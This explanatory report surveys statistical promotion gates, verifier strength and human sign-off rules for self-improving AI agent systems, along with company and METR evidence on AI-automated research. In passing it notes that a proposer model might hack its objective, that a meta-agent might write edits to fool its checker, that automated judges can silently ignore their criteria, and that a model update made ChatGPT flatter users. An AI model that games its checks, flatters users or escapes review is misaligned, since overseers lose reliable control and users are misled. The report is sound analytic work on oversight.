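A fixed program called the compiler checks each candidate design before it runs. It rejects any design that exceeds its budget, lacks a required permission or sends information in a loop. The proposer cannot edit the compiler, the promotion gate, the rollback rules, the limits on investment risk, the authorization rules, the accounting or the cut-off dates for data.

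Alzahrani excluded unrestricted code, which Meta Agent Search allows, to keep the gate's error rate measurable. Such code could change both the kinds of candidates that reach the gate and the way the system evaluates them. If the error rate then rose, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The drawback is that the proposer can never invent a new tool or a seventh specialist.

Each proposal also states a hypothesis, the mechanism behind it and an expected failure. A reviewer could use the expected failure to decide where to look, but models seem to be poor at predicting what their own edits will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 revised a coding agent and predicted which of 89 tasks each round's edits would fix or break. It correctly predicted 51.4% of the fixes, compared with 10.6% for random guessing, but only 11.1% of the newly broken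 tasks, compared with 5.4% for guessing. Alzahrani does not report how often the CMAS proposer's expected failures occurred.

### How the gate decides

Many self-improving systems keep any change that raises the test score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models while a second model revised their prompts, in a setting where one large improvement was available. Between 30% and 42% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on new questions. Every round used the same 40 questions, so the rule often accepted changes that had scored higher by luck.

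CMAS reduces the role of luck with *paired replay*. The candidate and the incumbent go through the same 26 simulated weeks, with the same information, market movements and tool responses. The gate measures each design's return minus the costs of running it, trading, switching designs and breaking soft rules. It then compares the two designs in four-week blocks and gives candidate c this score:

score(c) = D − √(2V · ln(2m/δ) / B)

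- D is the candidate's average gain over the incumbent.
- V is the variance of that gain between blocks.
- m is the number of candidates that month, which is 8.
- δ is the target error rate, which is 0.05.
- B is the number of effectively independent blocks, typically about 5.8.

The square root is a penalty for uncertainty. The candidate with the highest score replaces the incumbent if its score exceeds a margin of 0.02 and it passes the separate risk checks. In Alzahrani's worked example, D is 0.045 and V is 0.00018:

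penalty = √(2 × 0.00018 × ln 320 / 5.8) ≈ 0.019

score = 0.045 − 0.019 = 0.026

The gate promotes this candidate because its score of 0.026 is more than 0.02. A candidate with the same variance and an average gain of 0.035 would score 0.016, so the incumbent would stay. With twice as many independent blocks, the penalty would fall to 0.013 and the second candidate would pass.

The penalty grows with the number of candidates, because the best of eight is more likely to be ahead by luck than a single candidate is. A new design that passes the gate enters a simulated trial with limited authority. CMAS restores the incumbent if, for example, losses in the trial exceed 8%.

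### Results in 96 simulated markets

A *false promotion* occurs when the gate promotes a candidate whose true average gain is no larger than the margin of 0.02, so promoting a candidate with a small real improvement can count as false. The simulator estimates the true gain by running the candidate on 50 other market paths.

Alzahrani ran CMAS on 96 simulated market histories, with about 22 monthly decisions in each. About 72 of the 2,112 decisions were false promotions, a rate of 3.4%, below the 5% target. The gate replaced the incumbent in 58% of decisions, so false promotions made up 5.9% of all promotions. In only 0.4% of all decisions did the gate install a design worse than the incumbent on the gate's own measure.

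Each 26-week replay overlapped with the one a month earlier, so these decisions were not fully independent, and the proposer could learn from results that partly covered its next test. In a sealed rerun with fresh paths for every decision, the rate was 4.8%, just under the target.

| Method | Regret | Utility in new conditions | False promotions | Search tokens per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, never updated | 0.226 | 0.28 | not applicable | 50,000 |
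| AFlow-style search | 0.137 | 0.41 | 9.3% | 820,000 |
| MaAS-style selection | 0.116 | 0.44 | 8.2% | 780,000 |
| CMAS | 0.104 | 0.48 | 3.4% | 850,000 |

Regret is the average shortfall from a near-ideal sequence of teams. Alzahrani could compute regret because the simulator specifies how good each specialist is in each kind of market. Utility combines returns with risks and costs. CMAS did better on both measures than the strongest competitor, a version of MaAS, a method that selects an architecture for each query. CMAS's teams also cost 6% less to run. Its search used the most tokens of the methods compared, but less processor time than the two main competitors because the replays ran in parallel.

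Alzahrani also kept the gate fixed and replaced the proposer. With random candidates, the false-promotion rate was 3.2% and utility was 0.38. With candidates from the MaAS-style method, the rate was 3.5% and utility was 0.45. The gate therefore kept errors at about the same level regardless of proposal quality, while better proposals raised performance. Removing the correction for the number of candidates raised the false-promotion rate to 8.4%, and removing paired replay raised it to 6.1%.

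This is good evidence that a fixed gate can limit errors from different proposers, at least when the candidates come from a closed list and nobody is trying to fool the test. CMAS used Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, as its proposer. A stronger model might suggest better teams, but it might also be better at objective hacking.

### Limits of the evidence

The 5% target is not a mathematical guarantee, because the gate estimates the variance and the number of independent blocks from very little data. A fully valid bound would add a further penalty of about 0.45. The largest average gain among promoted candidates was 0.048, so a gate with that bound would have rejected every candidate. Alzahrani instead adjusted the gate on validation data and measured its errors on a separate test.

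The gate also omits some risks investors care about, such as the largest fall in value and the average of the worst losses. In 1.2% of decisions, it promoted a design that did better on the gate's measure but worse on the full measure. In another experiment, Alzahrani rewarded returns alone, and the gap between performance in the trial and after deployment kept growing.

One author did the whole study, including designing the benchmark and building the versions of the competing methods. A smaller test on historical market data had only 18 periods, too few to distinguish CMAS from the best competitor. The code and full decision logs were still being prepared for release.

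The trial deployment was also simulated. In one stream, the gate promoted the specialist in extreme losses just before market volatility collapsed, and the rollback came after a loss of 1.2%. Alzahrani recommends that a reviewer independent of the proposer's developers have the power to approve and stop changes, but the experiments did not test human approval. Alzahrani also warns that approval can become a formality, especially when the gate promotes often.

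### Errors over a whole sequence

The 5% target applies to each monthly decision, but a company that uses such a system for a year needs to know about all twelve. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false promotion in twelve updates would be:

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹² ≈ 34%

If false promotions were independent, about 53% of streams would contain at least one over their 22 updates. Only 11.4% did, or about 11 streams. Those streams contained all 72 false promotions, an average of six or seven each, or roughly 30% of their decisions.

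The errors clearly clustered, and Alzahrani does not explain why. One possible cause is the overlapping replays. Each simulated week counts in six or seven successive decisions, so a few lucky weeks could cause the gate to make several errors. Even if the average error rate is low, a company whose market resembled one of the 11 bad streams could see repeated errors.

One way to control the whole sequence is to divide the 5% among all the updates. With 22 updates, each would get 0.23%. In the worked example, the penalty would rise from 0.019 to 0.023, and the candidate would pass with a score of just under 0.022. Alzahrani describes this option but did not use it in the experiments.

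*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for self-improving systems in general. It limits the chance that a system ever accepts a change that brings no improvement, however many it tests. One schedule gives test number k an error allowance of 0.05 / [k(k + 1)]. The first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%, so later changes need much stronger evidence.

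ZayxShawn's PACE limits the risk of wrongly accepting a candidate only for each individual decision. It works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by 50% whenever only the candidate answers a question correctly, and halves whenever only the incumbent does. PACE accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

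In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a compromise called TRUST, which limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted. Because the limit applies to a proportion, each accepted change leaves room for slightly more error later. They compared TRUST with other gates on three benchmarks and two models, with 30 rounds in each run.

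| Gate | What it limits | Average gain in score | Accepted changes with no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | Nothing | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | Chance of error in each decision | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Two versions of the gate from Wu and colleagues | Chance of any error in the run | 0 and 2.8 points | 0% |
| TRUST | Expected share of errors | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The two strictest gates made no errors, but one accepted no changes and the other accepted only three across all its runs. With a few hundred test questions, a developer may have to choose between a strong guarantee for the whole run and any improvement at all.

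TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured results. With the settings in this comparison, it allows an expected 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more. Smaller losses don't count, so five successive losses of 9 points would lower the score by 45 points without a violation. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of gradual decline, called "bio-creep", in medical prediction models.

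### Five accepted edits and a sixth that failed

An edit that raises the average score can still break individual tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) found both gains and regressions across several harnesses and kinds of task. A gate meant to prevent regressions can reject any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule, but small losses still accumulated.

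In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 revised the harness of a customer-service agent for a simulated telecom company. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to follow the company's policy throughout each conversation. In each of rounds 2 to 6, the gate accepted an edit that added another reminder to follow a rule.

| Point in the run | Conversations that complied with policy |
|---|---|
| Start | 89.5% |
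| Round 4 | 100% |
| Round 6, after five reminders | 94.7% |
| Round 7, after the sixth reminder | 80.7% |
| Round 9, after a structural repair | 99.1% |

The score fell by 14.0 percentage points in round 7, or about 15% of its previous value, although the paper writes the loss as "-14.0%". The researchers concluded from the run's records that the reminders had begun to conflict with one another, and the repair replaced the whole set.

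The gate missed the earlier damage partly because it gave the agent two attempts at each task and counted one success as a pass. If the chance of success on each attempt falls from 90% to 70%, the chance of passing falls only from 99% to 91%, so the agent can become much less reliable at a task and still pass the next test.

Before the sixth edit, the model that reviewed proposals noted that all five earlier edits were of the same type, but it approved another because its past predictions had been accurate and the record contained no regressions. By then, compliance had fallen more than 5 points from its peak. The experiments treated changes of up to 5% in a single round as noise, so two smaller declines in a row could have gone unrecorded. The same model proposed and reviewed the edits, which made the review less independent.

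In a longer run with GPT-5.4 as the agent on 103 general research tasks, the success rate fell from 73.8% to 49.5% after 15 rounds, even though every accepted edit had passed the gate. When the researchers kept several versions of the harness and sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, the rate ended at 87.4%, because an edit for one group of tasks could no longer hurt performance on the others. Neither final rate was measured on held-out tasks.

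CMAS should be less prone to this kind of decline, because a candidate has to show a clear gain, not just avoid a visible loss. But its gate also compares each candidate only with the incumbent, so if the incumbent has declined, the next candidate has less to beat. A regular comparison with a fixed earlier version would reveal the total loss. In the telecom run, comparing round 6 with round 4 would have shown the decline before the sixth reminder went in.

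## Which changes need a person: a commercial platform that sorts them by reversibility

Human approval can become a formality when a gate promotes changes often, as Alzahrani warned, so a company that automates redesign has to choose which changes a person should review. De Wang and Peng Qi of Uniphore, a business software company, propose a rule for that choice in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*. Uniphore's platform repairs the agents it hosts by reading records of failed tasks, then changing an agent's prompt, tool definitions, skills (stored instructions for particular jobs) or model weights.

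Under the rule, a change may go live without human sign-off only if it meets two conditions:

- The platform has kept the old version, so undoing the change only means writing that version back.
- The automated checker that approves the change agrees closely enough with a trusted reference, and someone has measured that agreement.

If either condition fails, or nobody has measured it, the platform refuses to act without a person. It records a refusal separately from a rejection and notes the missing condition, so a reviewer can see which changes are waiting and why.

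Both conditions are necessary. To undo a mistake without the old version, the platform has to generate a new change and submit it to the same checker that approved the mistake. If rollback is easy but the checker is weak, the platform can keep replacing one poor version with another.

### How a useless checker can look accurate

Wang and Qi call the checker's agreement with the reference *verifier strength*. They measure it with the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

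σ = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP counts good results that the checker approves and TN counts bad results that it rejects. FP counts bad results that it approves, and FN counts good results that it rejects.

Suppose an agent handles 100 conversations, 90 well and 10 badly. One checker approves them all, and another tries to tell the good ones from the bad.

| | Approves everything | Tries to tell them apart |
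|---|---|---|
| Good conversations approved | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Bad conversations rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Verifier strength | 0 | 0.54 |

The first checker is more accurate, but it would never stop a bad change. The numerator of its MCC is 90·0 − 10·0 = 0 and the denominator is also 0, so the score is set to 0 by convention. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy can be badly inflated in this way when one outcome is much more common than the other.

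Companies still report simple percent agreement between automated judges and people. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent whose new prompts go live after offline checks and a staged rollout. Its automated judge matched human labels 87% of the time on 100 chats. If people had passed 87 of those chats, a judge that approved everything would have scored the same, so the 87% alone doesn't show how good LinkedIn's judge was. It was probably better than one that approves everything, since its agreement fell to 76% when the researchers removed one of its signals.

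Wang and Qi tested several checkers on 80 recorded conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. They compared the checkers' verdicts with those of a program that mainly checks whether the airline's database ended in the correct state. A language-model judge wrongly approved 4 of the 42 failures and wrongly rejected 8 of the 38 successes, for a strength of 0.70. All four wrong approvals came from repeats of a single task, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00.

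A single number also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. A simpler check, which compares the agent's actions with an expected list, had a similar strength of 0.67 but wrongly approved 21% of failures, twice the judge's rate. Wang and Qi therefore suggest a separate limit on wrong approvals where these have serious consequences. To show that its rate of wrong approvals is at most 5%, a checker would have to correctly reject about 59 different failed tasks in a row, because a checker with a 5% rate would reject all 59 only 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8% of the time. Wang and Qi's test set had 20 tasks in total, which is too few to show this.

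### Where each kind of change falls

| | Old version kept | Old version gone |
|---|---|---|
| Checker measured and strong enough | No person needed: edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills | Human sign-off |
| Checker weak or unmeasured | Human sign-off: weight updates | Human sign-off: fine-tuning without a saved copy |

The platform can reverse a weight update because it keeps the previous adapter, a small set of added weights, and can switch back to it. Weight updates still need a person because the checker that approves them is a language-model judge, and Wang and Qi found that such a judge can fail without warning. A filter that removes low-scoring examples from training data also lacks a workable checker, so the platform ships with the filter turned off.

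The top left cell is less secure than it looks, because Wang and Qi report no strength figures for the checkers that approve prompt, tool and skill edits in production. Their experiments also do not establish how strong a checker has to be. In their simulations, the strength below which harm began ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged. They recommend that each platform work out its own minimum based on how much damage a bad change would do.

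### A gate that gave the same score every time

The judge that failed was part of Uniphore's platform. Before fine-tuning a model, the platform collects records of an agent's work into a training set, and the judge, a language model, scores the set's diversity from 0 to 1. A set that scores too low is not supposed to reach training. The judge is instructed to reward sets built from many starting tasks and penalize sets dominated by a few. Its input includes the share of the most common task as a number.

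Uniphore had treated this gate as working because it always returned a score. Wang and Qi then gave it training sets whose imbalance they set by hand. With three starting tasks, the deployed judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or five sixths. It returned the same score after they removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt, and it never raised an error.

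In 9 of 37 configurations, the score was identical at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used the production judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, but 33 of the 37 configurations used it, so the count alone does not show that the model was at fault. A comparison on identical inputs is better evidence, because Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 changed their scores as the imbalance changed and Haiku did not.

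The same production judge worked with six starting tasks, where its score fell from 0.938 to 0.371 as the imbalance grew. For a different agent, it worked with three starting tasks but failed with four, five and eight. A gate that passes a test in one setup may therefore provide no check in another.

Wang and Qi describe the danger as a gate that approves anything. A constant value of 0.250 could also block every training set, depending on the cut-off, which they do not report. Either way, the decision does not depend on imbalance.

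They propose two inexpensive tests for this kind of silent failure:

- **Delete the signal.** Copy a real input, remove every trace of the property that the gate should judge, and run both versions the same number of times. If the scores match, the gate ignores the property. This took 40 calls.
- **Check the guarantees.** List the request settings that the gate depends on. For each one, send an input whose answer would differ if the service ignored the setting. Three settings failed at Uniphore. In one case, the company's own gateway dropped the required output format and forwarded the request without it.

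A developer has to repeat the first test whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes. Settings also need retesting, because providers and gateways change over time.

A more precise instruction fixed the gate. Wang and Qi told the judge to give a score of at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, and it did so in all 30 runs of a matched comparison. With the original wording, it never scored that low. The input already included this share as a number, so a line of ordinary code could have enforced the same limit without a language model.

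Other judges also ignore their criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of a grading criterion while leaving the medical answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Their judge was the small, older Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so stronger judges may do much better. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates such tests. It makes controlled changes to a judge's instructions or inputs and checks whether the verdict changes when it should, without needing correct answers for comparison. A judge that passes has reacted to the right property but may still judge it badly, so a developer still has to measure the judge's strength.

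### What a rollback restored

To test the other half of the rule, Wang and Qi ran experiments on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. They first ran the unchanged agent twice, because a language model's output varies from run to run, and 95% of the outcomes on the 20 test tasks matched. After they changed the prompt and then restored it from the stored copy, 95% matched again. This is expected, since the prompt was identical, but it provides a baseline for the harder case.

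They then hid the old prompt and asked the optimizer to undo the change. Its three attempts matched the original agent's outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of the training tasks. Two runs of the unchanged agent matched each other on 98%. The gate rejected all three attempts, so these figures describe what would have happened if one had gone live. The attempts were also close rewrites of one another, so they test only one kind of undo.

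Wang and Qi measured the effects that a rollback cannot reverse by deploying three approved prompt edits, one at a time, and comparing the outcomes with the original agent's. On average, 25% of tasks had a different outcome. Normal variation accounts for 8 percentage points of this, and the edits account for the other 17. Twenty outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went the other way, so the average success rate barely changed. A customer would notice a booking that went wrong, but a gate or dashboard that tracks only the average would miss nearly all of these changes.

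The evidence that weak checkers cause harm is much thinner. Wang and Qi simulated checkers of different strengths by flipping the reference's verdicts at random, then had each pick the best of eight prompts. The loss from picking with a useless checker was 6.7 percentage points, in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The eight prompts were too similar for a bad choice to matter much, and a clear answer would have required about 220 test tasks. Random flips may also do less harm than real errors because they tend to average out over many runs. The real judge made the same mistake on the same task each time.

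Wang and Qi evaluated their own employer's platform and applied the rule to it retrospectively. They tested only prompt edits from start to finish, and their verdicts on tools, skills and weights follow from the definitions. They exclude adversarial or misaligned agents, so the rule does not protect against a meta-agent that writes edits to fool its checker.

### Sorting changes by direction

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a runtime that scores the risk of each proposed action, then allows it, notifies someone or blocks it. The system may tighten its own policy without a person if the change passes a fixed set of tests, but a person must merge any change that loosens the policy. A fixed ordering of policies determines whether a change is stricter or looser, so the proposer cannot pass off a looser rule as a stricter one.

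In the demonstration, the system lowered the risk score threshold for notifications from 0.80 to 0.59, based on evidence of near misses. This tightening took effect automatically. Each proposal also includes a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the pipeline closes the proposal if the measured effect differs.

The two rules treat the same edits differently, assuming Uniphore's platform stored the setting in a prompt or tool definition and had a strong enough checker.

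| Change | Uniphore's rule | Soni's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 | No person | No person, after tests |
| Put it back to 0.80 | No person | Human merge |
| Permit a category of action that was blocked | No person | Human merge |

The second row shows an awkward consequence of Soni's rule. Undoing a mistaken tightening is a loosening, so on a literal reading the system can make itself too strict at night and then has to wait for a person in the morning before it can undo the change.

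Soni also requires evidence that each formal check can detect faults, so every check comes with deliberately broken versions of the system that it must catch. This serves the same purpose as deleting the signal at Uniphore. But the main check covers 291 states of a simplified model and leaves out the learned component that scores risk. If that component gives a dangerous action a low score, a modestly stricter threshold will not stop it. Soni wrote both the system and its tests, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded.

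A later gate in the same system covers changes that improve the agent's abilities and are not obviously stricter or looser. Much like Uniphore's rule, it requires a verified gain and a way to undo the change in one step. None of its five conditions requires a person's approval.

### What each rule would miss

Uniphore's rule is based on how easily the platform can restore a setting, regardless of what the setting does. An edit that lets an agent issue refunds without asking is as easy to reverse as a spelling correction. The harm from such an edit depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to make answers shorter, then removed it on April 20 because it had hurt coding quality. The instruction was one of several changes that led to complaints, and the company's own use and tests did not at first reproduce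 the problems. Changes to a model's weights can also do harm before they are reversed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update that led ChatGPT to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and began rolling it back three days later. People made both changes, but an automated loop with the same tests could have made them too.

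Soni's rule would send the refund edit to a person if the policy covered refunds. It would miss harmful tightening, such as a block that stops an agent from doing permitted work, unless the tests included that work. It also doesn't cover an instruction to write shorter answers.

Lonkar suggests sorting changes by consequence. A change of wording would be low impact, a change to task routing medium, and a change to payments, sensitive data or safety controls high. Approval requirements would be fixed before anyone sees the test results. This would catch the refund edit, but Anthropic's instruction would probably have counted as a change of wording, and so as low impact.

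Lonkar also raises a problem for Uniphore's measurements. A new design may write in a style that the checker overrates, so a strength measured on older designs may not apply to it. In a purely statistical simulation, a gate that ignored this bias accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 sequences when the bias was large. A gate that measured the bias separately for each candidate accepted no harmful changes. But it accepted only 66% of the good changes with 5,000 test cases and another 5,000 calibration cases for each candidate and measure, so many companies may not find the protection worthwhile.

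If a person reviews every change, the platform doesn't need to sort them, but changes take longer. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory in which experts must approve every change before it reaches production. When the paper was written, no proposed update to the system's knowledge base had passed that review. The paper does not explain why, so this is not evidence that the reviewers were overloaded.

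Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 decisions. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of all actions. The reviewer's decline follows an assumed fatigue curve, not measurements of people, but the simulation shows how extra reviews can leave less attention for dangerous cases.

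A company might also relax sign-off for kinds of change that reviewers have usually approved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record for each kind of action, because a combined approval rate can stay level while the rate for one kind rises and the rate for another falls. It also advises against more autonomy when unedited approvals and rollbacks are both rising. A high approval rate may then only mean that reviewers have stopped finding faults.

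All of these rules apply to one change at a time. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. Where possible, a gate replays the failed task along with behaviour that used to work. Of the 383 proposed rules it rejected this way, 211 had fixed the original failure but broken something else. A checker that tested only the original failure would have approved them.

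The gate did not prevent a slower decline. On one benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna began 0.017 ahead of an unmodified copy on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell 0.016 behind as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. This was the clearest decline among the five configurations with such data, and conflicting rules or too much text could have caused it. The gate had approved each rule, and anyone could have removed one. A second check retested the whole set, but only on recorded failures, and it ignored drops of less than 0.05 on any one case. As with HarnessX, regular comparison with the original agent could have revealed the decline, though anyone restoring the original rules would first have to retest them.

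## Automated research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the systems described so far changed a harness around a fixed model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI agents help to build the next model, so their work can end up in its weights, training data and training infrastructure. Few outsiders can inspect any of this. Toner and colleagues found that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

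### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the company reported a figure of $2,400 in its November update. These numbers measure effort rather than results, since an agent can work on a task all day and still fail.

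The update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Performance varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for users.

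These success rates depend on who judges success. In the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If those sessions failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the mix of tasks changes as they learn what agents do well. Successful tasks may still have needed human help, since someone intervened at least once in more than half of those in the four-to-eight-hour range.

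### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic uses a different measure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The paper's best-known figure is that Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

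The Chinese news site IT Home (IT之家) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through assistance and collaboration to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). "Led" refers to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude did not reach AL5 on any of the work Anthropic measured, but more than 90% of it was at the level of collaboration or above.

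For these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including chat messages, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The 26% is therefore Anthropic's estimate of its own product's role, made using that product. The two models can also share blind spots, as with the automated judges discussed earlier.

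The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much the work changed. A task counts only once it crosses the threshold from collaboration to leadership. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it.

The companies' headline figures are not comparable. OpenAI's 46% is agents' success rate on tasks of a certain length that researchers gave them. Anthropic's 26% is a share of the company's research work, and it doesn't measure how often Claude did that work well.

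### Doing research and choosing it

At both companies, AI does much more of the work of carrying out research than of deciding what to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

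The share of output is a poor measure of influence, though. One sentence can be enough to drop a project whose code may run to thousands of lines. An agent could greatly affect research directions while writing very little about them, for example through how it summarizes an experiment.

An assessment of automated research by the Institute for Progress, a US policy research group, reviews some evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to test. In one project it describes, Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety and achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. But the comparison group was small, and the problem already had a clear measure of progress.

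Even if AI never learns to choose well, it can speed up research a lot by executing faster. Suppose choosing directions takes a fraction d of researchers' time, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / [d + (1 − d)/k]

If choosing takes 5% of the time and AI does the rest ten times faster, research goes 6.9 times faster. The speed-up cannot exceed 20 times, however fast AI does the rest, because choosing still takes as long as before. If choosing takes 20% of the time, the limit is 5 times. The calculation assumes that computing power never runs short and that ten times as many results do not take longer to evaluate. OpenAI, by contrast, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

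This division of labour complicates human sign-off, because people still make the most important decisions but increasingly base them on code, experiments and analyses that agents produced.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The most detailed outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team studied benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

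METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. By that estimate, the pace would have risen by about 20% without AI's help, instead of doubling.

The estimate is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

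Evidence from public models alone supports a weaker conclusion. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public data could be read as showing one large jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The results for unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects very fast progress, thinks these results confirm what people inside the companies had been saying. A more limited conclusion is that outsiders who test only released models may notice an acceleration months late.

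Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers know that a stronger case exists but cannot tell how strong it is.

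Testing may not get easier. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### How Anthropic came to report meeting its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. In May, months before the November assessment, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The risk report relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

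Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed a revised threshold for automated research among its changes. METR reviewed two sections of the report, each on very different terms.

| METR's work on Anthropic | Evidence METR used | Anthropic's control over publication | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review, on misaligned models | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact the review; made no redactions | Risk probably low |
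| November review, on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Catastrophic risk low, but models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July |
| November assessment of acceleration | Internal data and interviews | Redacted most of the most informative evidence | Progress about twice as fast |

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, which becomes less reassuring as models improve. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material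 withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On November 5, the same day as the assessment of acceleration, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR considered it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

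Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from its current models.

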